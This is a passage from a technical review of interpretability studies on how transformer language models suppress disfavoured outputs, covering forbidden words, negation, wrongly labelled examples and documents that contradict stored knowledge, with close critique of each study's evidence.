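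Other late neurons adjust confidence without targeting a particular word. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has almost no direct effect on the logits but greatly increases the size of the final vector. The normalisation then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the gaps between logits. If that number grows by a quarter, a lead of 4 logits becomes 3.2. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) also describes last-layer neurons in Pythia 410M that push the output towards the overall frequency of tokens. Lv and colleagues found a similar effect in the last MLP of GPT-2 small.

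Models also routinely lower the score of the word they have just read. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that more than 80% of the neurons that detect a particular token lower that token's score as the next word.

### A baseline for late drops

All of this happens in ordinary text, so a late drop counts as suppression of a particular value only if it is larger than the drop in a matched neutral run. The layer-by-layer figures for letter counting don't include this comparison, and they cover only prompts that the model answered wrongly.

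The neutral run also has to be matched for how strongly the model predicts the value before the last layers, since both copy suppression and suppression neurons respond to likely words. Let $u$ be the value's lead over some reference answers as it enters the last layers, and let $d(u)$ be the average late drop in neutral text for a value with that lead. The suppression specific to the pressured run is then

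$$\text{excess} = \text{observed drop} - d(u).$$

Suppose that late layers routinely remove a fifth of any lead.

| Run | Lead before the last layers | Observed drop | Expected drop | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pressured, value strongly predicted | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Pressured, value already weakened | 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A simple comparison with the neutral run would wrongly show suppression in the second row and miss it in the third. The value should also occur equally often in the pressured and neutral prompts, so that copy suppression doesn't create a difference between them.

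### Illegal digits in a Sudoku model

Sudoku makes it easier to see why a component lowers an output, because the rules determine which digits are illegal. Each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on the step-by-step solutions of 2.7 million puzzles. Each of its output tokens places one digit in one cell, which gives 729 possible placements. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

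An illegal digit counts as a disfavoured value here because the model would place it in the same cell on another board. From layer 4 onward, linear probes could identify with perfect accuracy which digits each row, column and box already contained. Overwriting this information to mark the model's chosen digit as already present changed its top prediction in almost every case.

The middle-layer attention heads use this information. Many of them concentrate on one region of the board, lowering the logits of digits already present there and raising those of the missing ones. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three heads by mean ablation over 1,280 puzzles. The last two columns give the average change in the logits of illegal placements.

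| Head | Relative depth | Region | In the head's own region | In a comparable region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | 0.50 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | 0.63 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | 0.75 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Removing a head weakened the suppression of illegal digits only in that head's own region. This is expected under gradual suppression if several heads respond independently to different reasons for ruling a digit out. Suppose there is an 8 directly above the central cell. L4H6 lowers the logit for 8 in the central cell because the two cells share a column, and two layers later L6H3 lowers it again because they share a box. If their average effects add up, the two heads together lower it by about 2.4 logits.

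Kniazev and Fijalkow did not report removing these heads together, so the heads' summed effect is an assumption. They measured logits, which don't show whether the model would ever have placed an illegal digit. Because the heads also promote missing digits, a legal digit's lead over an illegal one comes partly from the increase in the legal digit's score.

### A late decision about the cell

The last MLP instead contains 91 neurons that detect when a cell has only one possible digit left. Each neuron responds to a single cell, and together they cover all 81. These neurons don't seem to choose the digit, since the logit lens showed that the correct digit already ranked first among the cell's nine digits in 98.8% of cases before this MLP acted.

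Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, which leaves the gaps between them almost unchanged. This lifts the whole cell above the other cells on the board, and the correct digit wins because it already had the highest score in its cell. The model therefore chooses which cell to fill late, after it has chosen the digit to put there.

Ablation confirmed this on 1,000 boards with two such cells. Averaging out the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill lowered the correct placement's logit by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The correct placement in the other cell gained 0.66 logits. (The neurons' output weights alone suggest a boost of only about 3, probably because that estimate leaves out how strongly they fire.)

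The same network thus contains both gradual suppression and a late decision, which a careless reader could confuse. The probability of the correct placement jumps at the last MLP, so a layer-by-layer plot could suggest that the model chooses the digit there. The illegal digits in that cell also rise at that point, even though earlier heads have been lowering them, so someone who examined only the last layer would miss the suppression.

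### From a puzzle to a general language model

The Sudoku model shows that a transformer can learn to suppress an output in several separate steps. It gives little reason to expect that a general language model treats moral or cultural values the same way. The Sudoku model is also very shallow, with only one layer between the last of the three tested heads and the final decision.

More importantly, the Sudoku model learned from a solver that only places digits the rules still allow, so an illegal digit is wrong in every training example. A statement about divorce, by contrast, may be likely in one document and unlikely in the next. A chatbot's developers may also later train it to refuse to make that statement, while the Sudoku model has no second stage of training that conflicts with the first. Specialised heads suit Sudoku because the reasons for ruling out a digit divide neatly into rows,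 columns and boxes, but the reasons for withholding an opinion may not divide so neatly.

A component in a small model can resemble one in a larger model but work differently. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found pairs of heads in small sorting models that resembled the copying and copy-suppressing heads of GPT-2. In GPT-2, the suppressing heads come after the copying heads and respond to the word those heads have copied. In the sorting models, they work in parallel, so the suppressing head cannot respond to the copying head's output and only slightly adjusts the combined result.

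## Words the model is told not to say

An instruction such as "do not use the word Paris" puts the disfavoured value in the prompt. This identifies the word to avoid, but it also gives the attention heads another copy of the word to pick up. The setup is convenient for experiments because the control run is the same question without the instruction, and the instruction specifies which word to follow through the layers.

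### A forbidden answer in a 28-layer model

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts, each with one expected word. Some were idioms with the last word missing, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the", and others required a fact, a piece of common knowledge or the missing word in an invented scene. The control version of the prompt instructed the model to answer in one word, and the other version also named the expected word and instructed the model not to use it.

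Some words are harder to avoid than others, so the study measures how likely the model was to say each word before anyone forbade it:

$$P_0 = \sum_{s \in S} P(s)\; P(\text{the word ends after } s).$$

Here $S$ is the set of spellings that count as the word, with or without a capital or a leading space. The last factor keeps "cat" from counting when the model is writing "category". $P_0$, which the study calls "semantic pressure", is simply the word's probability in the control run.

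The model broke the rule more often when $P_0$ was higher. Over 16 sampled answers per prompt, it used the forbidden word 5.4% of the time when $P_0$ was below 0.2, and 43.9% of the time when $P_0$ was 0.8 or more. In the three bands between, the rates were 14.1%, 21.4% and 21.9%. In every band above the lowest, the rate was well under the word's probability in the control run, so forbidding the word made it less likely on average. The instruction could have made the word more likely on average only in the lowest band, where $P_0$ may have been close to zero for many words.

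Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero until layer 21, whether or not the model later obeyed. In layers 22 to 27, it kept rising in runs where the model disobeyed, but peaked around layer 25 and then fell in runs where the model obeyed.

The flat stretch up to layer 21 is weak evidence about the instruction's effect. *The Shape of Wisdom* found that factual answers in Qwen2.5-7B become readable only at layer 20, even when no instruction forbids them. Answers in this model form late, so anything that lowers a formed answer has to act later still. The peak at layer 25 doesn't prove suppression either, because the probability of a word that trails a rival can rise and then fall as the distribution sharpens.

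The patching results are more informative. Rana copied the residual stream from the control run into the run with the instruction, one layer at a time, on 250 prompts spread evenly over the five bands. The table gives the change in the forbidden word's probability, in percentage points.

| Patched layers | Runs that failed | Runs that obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | less than 1 either way | less than 1 either way |
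| 18 and 19 | down by 0 to 1 | up by 1 to 3 |
| 20 to 23 | down by 5 to 14 | up by 1 to 6 |
| 24 and 25 | down by 14 to 15 | up by 2 to 7 |
| 26 and 27 | down by 11 to 14 | up by 24 to 38 |

A patch at the last layer always restores the control result, so the largest recovery in the runs that obeyed, 38 points, is probably just the instruction's full effect. The earlier patches are more informative. Those at layer 25 or earlier restored at most 7 points, so the remaining layers still suppressed the word even when given the control run's state. In the panel experiments on sycophancy, by contrast, a clean stream inserted at layer 18 of 32 restored nearly everything.

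This is some of the best evidence for late gating so far, but scoring the patches by probability can make suppression look more abrupt than it is. Suppose that six layers each take one logit off a word that would otherwise have tied with its only rival. A patch after the fourth layer leaves the word two logits behind, with a probability of 12%, and a patch after the sixth brings it to 50%. Even suppression would then seem to happen mostly in the last two layers. Scoring the same patches by the logit gap could distinguish a gate in layers 26 and 27 from gradual suppression that begins around layer 22.

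So in the experiment every answer forms late, and in the runs where the model obeys, it also suppresses the answer late. The model's answers appear at layer 20 or 21 of 28, which leaves few layers in which gradual suppression could differ from late suppression.

### What the last layer adds

The direct logit attribution results at layer 27, the last layer, don't quite fit a gate. For the words with $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the attention block lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.18 in successful runs and 0.78 in failed ones, while the MLP raised it by 9.66 and 12.43 respectively. The layer therefore raised the forbidden word's logit overall, even when the model avoided the word. Most of the difference between successful and failed runs came from the size of the MLP's increase.

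If the word's probability fell at that layer, the logits of competing words must have risen more, which would be outscoring. The MLP may add several logits to every plausible word, in which case a boost of 9.66 could be a relative loss. Figures for the word the model produced instead would settle this.

In the failed runs, restoring the control state made the forbidden word less likely, so the instruction seems to have backfired. This is probably partly a selection effect. The patching sample has as many prompts with a low $P_0$ as with a high one, and when the model says a word it would hardly ever say without the instruction, the instruction very likely made that word more probable.

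The first version of the paper, from January 2026, went further and attributed 87.5% of failures to priming, mainly because the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to "do not". But it did not count how often this also happened in successful runs, and its averages suggest that it usually did. Among high-probability words, the forbidden word received 0.200 of the attention to the instruction in successful runs and 0.205 in failed ones, while "do not" received about 0.14 in both. Rana later corrected this and several coding errors, and reran every experiment. Patches in the earliest layers had appeared to change the word's probability by 0.10 or more, but in the corrected version they do almost nothing.

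*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) places the important steps earlier. It disabled attention heads one at a time and measured the change in a model's tendency to say a forbidden word. Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to hold the word back, those in layers 8 to 16 worked in both directions, and those from layer 20 onward mattered less. Out of more than 1,000 heads, 15 to 20 accounted for at least 80% of the "rebound", the tendency to say a word because the prompt forbids it.

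The two results can both be right. Some head has to detect "do not" before any later component can act on it, so disabling that head will stop the suppression, whichever layer lowers the word's probability. Ablation finds every component that suppression depends on, including those that only process the instruction.

Banning an opinion differs from banning a word. A developer who tells a chatbot not to take sides on abortion has named a topic, and thousands of sentences would comply. The model may choose how to comply many words before it reaches a point where it could state a view. The late layers would then have little left to suppress at any one position.

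### Lowering the wrong word or raising the right one

A prompt can also make an answer factually wrong, as in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". A model could handle this by lowering the score of "frog" or by raising the score of "dog". In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call these suppression and construction. They tested six base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they used "not" or "indeed".

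The models scored the right answer above the wrong one 92–97% of the time with "indeed", but only 45–58% of the time with "not", which is about chance. Yet "not" moved the scores in the right direction in 95–98% of pairs. If "dog" trails "frog" by 6 logits after "indeed" and by 1 after "not", the negation has affected the scores, but the model still gives the wrong answer. The yes/no experiments had a similar pattern, in which the evidence shifted the margin but not past zero. Here, though, the bias favours a different word in each prompt, so a single fixed threshold would not obviously correct it.

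Zhou and colleagues traced much of the error to attention heads past the middle of the network that promote words associated with "amphibian". They switched a head off by letting the final position attend only to itself and the first token. This ablation is fairly gentle, since the final position already gave those two tokens 64–80% of its attention. They applied it to every attention block from a chosen layer to the end, and looked for the starting layer that gave the best accuracy on negated prompts.

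| Model | Normal accuracy | Best accuracy | Heads off from layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 | 0.66 |

Accuracy on the "indeed" prompts was by then nearly as high as in the intact model, so the heads contributed little to accuracy there. The gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they report results. The model still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

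In these failures "dog" is the disfavoured value, and a rising rival appears to hold it back. Zhou and colleagues call the responsible heads "late-layer", but in Llama the harmful heads cluster around layer 17, just past the middle. According to Chen and colleagues, answer retrieval begins at about the same place in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Switching off attention in much later layers made little difference. The heads may simply be retrieving the most familiar word associated with "amphibian" at the stage where the model retrieves answers.

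Alignment training can't be the cause, since all six are base models. In OLMo-2 checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts falls sharply early in pretraining and then partly recovers, as if the model learned which words go together before it learned how "not" affects them.

To find out how the models get negation right, Zhou and colleagues traced the word "not" through the network. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell from the activations at "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it. Attention around layer 14 then carried the result to the final position, and disabling attention there sharply reduced accuracy. They read the output of these attention blocks with the logit lens and had a language model check the ten most promoted and ten most demoted tokens. For "not gas" the blocks promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" they promoted "America". In over 80% of prompts, at least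 one layer promoted something related to the negated idea. In over 30%, at least one layer demoted words for the thing itself, such as "Europeans" when the prompt ruled out Europe. Both effects peaked at layer 14.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models do both but mainly construct. The percentages support this less strongly than they appear to, because they measure how often the checker found a match, not how many logits each effect contributes. A match is also easier to find for "not in Asia" than for "Asia", because many more words fit the first description. Running the same check on the "indeed" prompts would show how often it finds a match by chance.

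However, other evidence supports the same conclusion. The sparse autoencoder features behind the correct answers promoted recognisable words, such as "Windows" for operating systems that are not open source, and demoted mostly meaningless ones. The researchers found such features in only 8 of the about 20 prompts they inspected by hand. Yoon and colleagues' results on negated questions also fit this conclusion.

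When negation succeeds, it looks more like early redirection than like a gate. The phrase "an animal that is not an amphibian" describes a set of acceptable answers, so the model can promote one of them. If a model is told "Do not use the word Paris" and then asked for the capital of France, it has no such alternative. This may be why lowering the forbidden word seems to matter more in the forbidden-word experiment. Moral questions probably include both kinds, since a model that must not endorse one side of a dispute can sometimes promote a neutral summary and sometimes can only refuse.

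### Reading a concept that the prompt forbids

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Their 17 concepts included politics, religion, violence and self-harm, so the study is closer to moral values than most work on single words, though these concepts are topics rather than positions on them.

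Each prompt set a scene, such as an arctic landscape, and then either stopped there, asked the model to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one. The researchers trained linear probes at every layer to distinguish sentences about the concept from similar sentences without it, then applied the probes to the prompts. A score near 1 means the probe classifies the concept as present.

| Where the probe reads | Layer | Scene only | Forbidden | Requested |
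|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words for the concept | 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| The words for the concept | 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |
| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 |

At the words "white bear" in the prompt, the probe could decode the forbidden concept at every layer. But its scores at layer 0, which appears to be the embedding, are the same to three decimals whether the prompt forbade the white bear or asked for one. No layer has processed the words at that point, so the probe is detecting the words themselves, and it will keep detecting them for as long as the residual stream carries them.

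The last token is nearer to where the model's answer begins, but the high score there has an equally simple explanation. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" ends with other words. This would explain why the probe scored a request for a white bear slightly lower than a scene without one. In deeper layers the order changed, because the score for the forbidden concept declined while the score for the requested one stayed high. This would be expected if the model retrieves a concept mainly when it is going to use it.

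Ramnauth and Scassellati were aware of the wording problem and included several controls:

- The training sentences without the concept included difficult ones, such as "A large animal moved through the snow."
- Some prompts forbade a description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions") in place of the name.
- Others forbade something unrelated, such as flowers.

The description still produced scores well above those for the scene alone. They peaked at layer 1 in Llama and layer 0 in Mistral-7B, where a probe can use little except the vocabulary, and "white", "mammal" and "arctic" strongly suggest a white bear. In Gemma-7B-IT they peaked at layer 28, the last, but the curve was nearly flat. It averaged 0.42 above the scene-only score in the early layers, 0.38 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. A control could remove this problem by mentioning the white bear in every prompt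 and varying only whether the model may write about it.

The unrelated instruction is the more informative control for the text that the models wrote. Text written under a ban on a concept was slightly closer in meaning to that concept than text written for the scene alone (0.285 against 0.273), which the paper treats as leakage. But text written under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, was closer still (0.297). Part of that difference arises because about 12% of those texts named the concept, whereas the analysis excluded any text that broke a ban. Even so, the comparison gives no evidence that banning a concept draws text towards it more than banning something else does.

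Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational and do not claim that the concept is more active when forbidden than when requested. Their result is compatible with every account of suppression, because a word in the prompt can still be decoded at its own position whether or not the model suppresses it at the output.

### Thinking of a word while copying a sentence

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested Claude models with two opposite instructions. The models were told to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In both cases the correct output was the sentence alone.

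Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and a direction for the word, averaged over the copied sentence. The direction was the model's activations on a prompt about that word minus the average over prompts about other words. All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. When told not to, most still represented it more strongly than unrelated words. Sentences that merely mentioned the word in a positive or negative way, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none.

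The gap between the two instructions typically opened in the second half of the network and narrowed towards the end. By the last layer, the word had faded to the level of unrelated words in Claude Opus 4.1 but was still above that level in the Claude 3 models.

A 2026 replication found the same gap in 14 open-weight models ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. The fading was clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, and absent from the Tulu 3 models. The fading also varied by word. In Qwen3-14B, "mirrors" faded before the output but "denim" did not.

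A word that is present through the middle layers and gone by the last looks very much like the work of a late gate. Lindsey suggests a duller possibility, which is that a capable model becomes so sure of the next word in the sentence that this crowds out everything else. The measure itself makes this plausible. If the stream has length $c$ along the word's direction and length $r$ in all other directions, then

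$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2 + r^2}} .$$

With $c = 3$ and $r = 10$, the similarity is 0.29. If later layers write so much about the next word that $r$ grows to 40, the similarity drops to 0.07, although $c$ is still 3 and no layer has removed "aquariums". Reporting $c$ separately would show whether any layer subtracts the word.

The replication tested this explanation by comparing the layers at which confidence in the next word rose and the silent word faded. Confidence usually rose first, as crowding out requires. But the correlation between the two depths was only weakly positive, and it was significant in only two models. A related measure, how concentrated the whole distribution was, showed no correlation with fading. This is only weak evidence against crowding out, because the depth at which confidence formed varied by less than four layers from word to word, compared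 with 4.5 to 16.4 layers for the fading, and such a narrow range can easily hide a real relationship.

A better reason to doubt that the fading is a gate is that Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that still represented the word strongly at the last layers copied the sentence without writing the word. "Aquariums" is an unlikely next word in an unrelated sentence, so a model can keep it out of the text without suppressing it.

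## False examples and documents that contradict memory

A prompt can contradict what a model learned in training by including wrongly labelled examples or a document that gives a different answer. The model may follow either the prompt or its training, and the disfavoured value is the answer from whichever one it doesn't follow.

### Wrongly labelled examples

Models can learn a task from a few worked examples, but they also pick up the mistakes in those examples. To find where in the model the mistakes take effect, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave eleven models up to 40 examples whose labels were all wrong in a consistent way. In a toy version, tomatoes, garlic and kale are labelled "sport", and the model must then give the category of a beet. The 14 main datasets covered tasks such as judging sentiment, topic and hate speech, and the models had between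 410 million and 20 billion parameters.

Halawi and colleagues decoded a label at every layer with the logit lens. In tasks with two labels, they corrected for output bias by counting a label as chosen only when its probability was above its own median for the dataset. Accuracy tended to rise with depth after correct examples, but after false examples it rose in the same way at first and then fell, so an intermediate layer usually classified better than the final one. They call this overthinking. Their "critical layer" is the one where the accuracy gap between correct and false examples first reaches half its final size.

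| Model | Layers | Critical layer on most datasets | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 13–14 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 13–17 | 0.41–0.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 9 | 0.28 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, instruction-tuned | 44 | 10–13 | 0.23–0.30 |

Half of the accuracy loss from false examples therefore occurs by about the middle of the network, and sometimes much earlier. The researchers nevertheless attribute the loss mainly to late attention heads, based on experiments in which they zeroed all the attention heads, all the MLPs or both beyond a chosen layer. The table gives average accuracy after false examples.

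| Model | Zeroed after layer | Intact model | No late attention | No late MLPs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, late attention explains nearly all of the improvement. In GPT-NeoX, no ablation changed accuracy by more than the standard error of about 1.5 points.

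Even in GPT-J, the late layers cause less than half of the accuracy loss from false examples. With everything after layer 16 zeroed, the model scored 64.0% after correct examples and 47.7% after false ones, a gap of 16.3 points. The intact model's gap was 28.1 points, so 58% of it was already present at layer 16. In GPT-NeoX, the gap was 16.1 points at layer 32 and 16.5 points at the final layer.

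The researchers also looked for individual heads that copy false labels. They gave each head a score for how much attention the final input $x$ pays to the labels $y_i$ of examples from its own class, minus the average for each other class:

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} A(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} A(x, y_i).$$

Here $A$ is the attention weight and $K$ is the number of labels. Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy after correct examples only slightly. Zeroing random heads had almost no effect. The researchers chose the five heads using only the toy task, so the result doesn't come from fitting the choice to the test data. Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, is one of the datasets closest to a question of values. There the gap narrowed by 28.6%,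 but accuracy after correct examples fell by 6 points.

On the toy task, the five heads favoured the false label over the true one by an average of 6.5 logits. Heads that attend to a label and copy it would be expected to raise its score, so these heads probably raise the false label's score rather than lower the true one's, though the difference alone doesn't prove this.

It is also doubtful that the true label was ready for output before accuracy fell. With the median correction, the lens can detect a label that is slightly more probable than usual, even if its probability is tiny. Without the correction, early accuracy was much noisier and sometimes no better than guessing. The gap between correct and false examples opened as the models began to give the labels more than a tiny probability.

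The late change may simply mean that the model has learned new labels after seeing 40 reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) hypothesise that models first solve a task and then map the answer to the labels in use. If so, a late switch from "positive" to "negative" could be the model translating its answer into the new labels. Halawi and colleagues tested a related idea by replacing the two words with "A" and "B". Intermediate layers did better than chance with the real words but not with the letters, and the researchers conclude that the labels' true meaning matters. We would expect the same difference if the model were translating, though, because the lens can't detect "A" or "B" until the model has done the mapping.

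The pattern appeared in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so alignment training did not create it. It did depend on the prompt's wording, since accuracy on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, rose and then fell for only ten of fifteen prompt formats.

### One false example among eight

Belrose and colleagues later found overthinking with the tuned lens too. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) reports newer experiments that put less pressure on the model and use tasks it could not solve from prior knowledge, without examples. The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the examples show what an unknown arithmetic sign means, but a single example uses a different operation from the rest.

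One false example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points and by as much as 58, and accuracy was still lower when seven correct examples accompanied it. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, 81% of the wrong answers followed the false example's rule.

Linear probes could decode both rules from the early-to-middle layers, but the logit lens showed no noticeable probability for either until the late layers. Jiao and colleagues infer that models create the conflict in the earlier layers and resolve it in the later ones. However, the logit lens can't decode most answers until the late layers anyway, so the gap may partly reflect the difference between the two methods. Here are the average probabilities at the last five layers they report.

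| Prompt | Rule | Earliest | | | | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples correct | Correct | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| One false example | Correct | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| One false example | False | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The correct rule's fall from 0.52 to 0.05 doesn't show that the model suppresses it near the output, because the false rule falls at the same layers and the correct rule also dips when all the examples agree. The correct rule stays ahead on average, so these figures don't show where the false rule overtakes it in the prompts the model gets wrong.

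Jiao and colleagues then masked up to ten heads at a time, either early-to-middle heads that attend strongly to particular examples and respond to changes in them, or late heads whose direct contribution shifts away from the correct rule. The largest relative gains in accuracy were 11% for the earlier heads and 10% for the late ones, both in the two smallest models. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, masking either type raised accuracy by at most 5%, although masking random heads tended to reduce it. In Qwen3-4B, masking the earlier heads also weakened the late heads' shift towards the false rule, which suggests that some of the late effect originates in earlier heads.

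### A document against stored knowledge

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. If a document contradicts what the model learned, the model may ignore it. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) say that the early layers reflect the document, but stored knowledge progressively overrides it in deeper layers. They attribute this to certain feed-forward blocks. Here the disfavoured value is the document's answer, and the model expresses the remembered answer instead.

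The paper's evidence for gradual loss is weaker than this description suggests. It applies the logit lens to 500 conflicts from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and records the rank of the correct answer at each layer. In 282 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. It lost first place before the last layer in 154 of these cases and only at the last layer in the other 128. The paper shows the rank at every layer for just two prompts, one of each kind, and gives no average curve. It tests its repair on four Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but doesn't name the model used for the counts.

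45% of the losses occurred in the final step, which looks more like late gating than gradual suppression. But ranks can't distinguish the two, because an answer can stay in first place while its lead shrinks from 5 logits to 0.1, and the last layer may then remove only the remaining 0.1.

The document's answer reaching first place is also weak evidence that the model had settled on it. Attention heads could copy a prominent word from the document to the answer position before the model has matched it to the question. The lens's bias towards the input token wouldn't explain the ranking, because the document's answer is usually at an earlier position. To test for copying, one could add another word of the same type to the document, such as a second number, and count how often it also reaches first place. If it does so nearly as often as the document's answer, the readings show copied input.

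One of the two published examples raises a similar doubt about the winning answer. The question asks how many episodes there were in season 5 of a television series. The correct answer, 111, ranks high in the middle layers, and the model then outputs 5. Ma and colleagues treat this as memory overriding the document, but the model could have copied the 5 from the question.

To find the responsible feed-forward blocks, they first choose a target token that the document makes more likely and that the last layer attends to. A block counts as suppressive if its output $m_l$ lowers that token's logit directly, that is, if $r_t \cdot m_l < 0$, where $r_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix. They then remove the harmful part by adding

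$$\phi_l = -\frac{r_t \cdot m_l}{\lVert r_t \rVert^2}\, r_t .$$

The method picks the blocks afresh each time and can pick them at any depth, so it doesn't identify a fixed group of deep layers. A negative product also isn't a sign of conflict by itself. The method's list included more than 70% of the layers that a separate causal test identified as interfering, but a rule that flagged half of all layers at random would include 50% of them.

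The repair raised the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that followed the document from 60.7% to 79.3% on NQ-Swap, where the documents contain plausible substitutes for the real answers. An older method that only contrasts the model's final outputs with and without the document reached 80.1%. Because a correction at the output does as well on this test, we can't tell from the improvement where the model lost the document's answer.

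*CoRect* attributes the wrong answer to feed-forward blocks and *Overthinking the Truth* attributes it to attention, but the two conclusions are compatible. The wrong answer in *CoRect* comes from memory, and feed-forward blocks are a likely source of stored facts. In *Overthinking the Truth* it comes from the prompt, and attention has to carry anything that comes from earlier text.

### Steering a model from copying to recall

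Jin's doctoral thesis (2024), *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, describes such conflicts as a competition between mechanisms and reports that changing attention at certain positions controls a mechanism's strength. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied the competition by pushing models from one source of answers to the other. In these conflicts, models normally answer from the document, so the disfavoured value is the remembered fact.

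For example, a model has learned that Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but a document places it in the Americas. In an irrelevant version of the document, "Americas" appears in a sentence about gardening. The researchers averaged the activations at that word over 7,642 cases covering 27 relations, such as continent and place of death. They then subtracted the average for relevant documents from the average for irrelevant ones to get a steering vector. Adding the vector pushes the model to treat the document as irrelevant, and subtracting it does the opposite.

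With the contradicting document in the prompt, Gemma2-2B almost never gave the true answer. It answered 66% of one benchmark's questions correctly after the researchers added 30 times the vector at the contradicting word in layer 6 of 26. T5Gemma-2B reached at most 74% and the smaller OLMo-2-1B only 25%, also with early interventions.

In Gemma, the layers after the intervention attended less to "Americas" and more to "Elkhorn Ridge", and the output switched to the remembered answer. When the researchers steered the last token of the prompt instead, the model copied less but did not recall the true answer. If a late gate had been suppressing the true answer, weakening the copied answer should have led the model to output it. Early redirection fits these results better, since the model seems to take the continent from the document instead of retrieving it from the name of the ridge.

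However, 30 times an average difference is a large intervention, and it sharply worsened the model's predictions of text. It may have made the contradicting word unreadable, leaving the model with only its memory. Adding a random vector of the same size at that word would test this. Inducing copying took only a tenth of the strength and worked at several positions, perhaps because the models were instructed to copy an answer from the document if they could find one.

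Values may have no close equivalent to this route from a name to a stored fact. A question about whether divorce is justified contains no name that is tied to one fixed answer, as "Elkhorn Ridge" is. The model could still copy an answer from a document that argues for one side, so such a document might displace the model's usual opinion more easily than a false document displaces a fact.

### Forcing a right or wrong answer

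In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended answers to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport rather than letting a model choose them. One question was whether a retired 68-year-old client should buy high-yield bonds or treasury bonds. Marín ran each question with the right answer, with a wrong answer and with no answer, then subtracted the no-answer activations from the other two sets and compared the results.

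Call these differences $d^+$ for the right answer and $d^-$ for the wrong one. In the six models with usable results, their average lengths were nearly equal, but their directions separated through the middle layers until the cosine of the angle between them was between 0.65 and 0.80. If both have length $r$ and the angle is $\theta$, the distance between the two runs is

$$\lVert d^+ - d^- \rVert = r\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)} .$$

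A cosine of 0.7 therefore puts the runs about $0.77r$ apart. Neither answer produces a stronger signal on average, so a monitor that measured only length would miss the difference. Linear probes distinguished the runs best at relative depths of 0.21 to 0.52, with peak accuracy between 74% and 85%.

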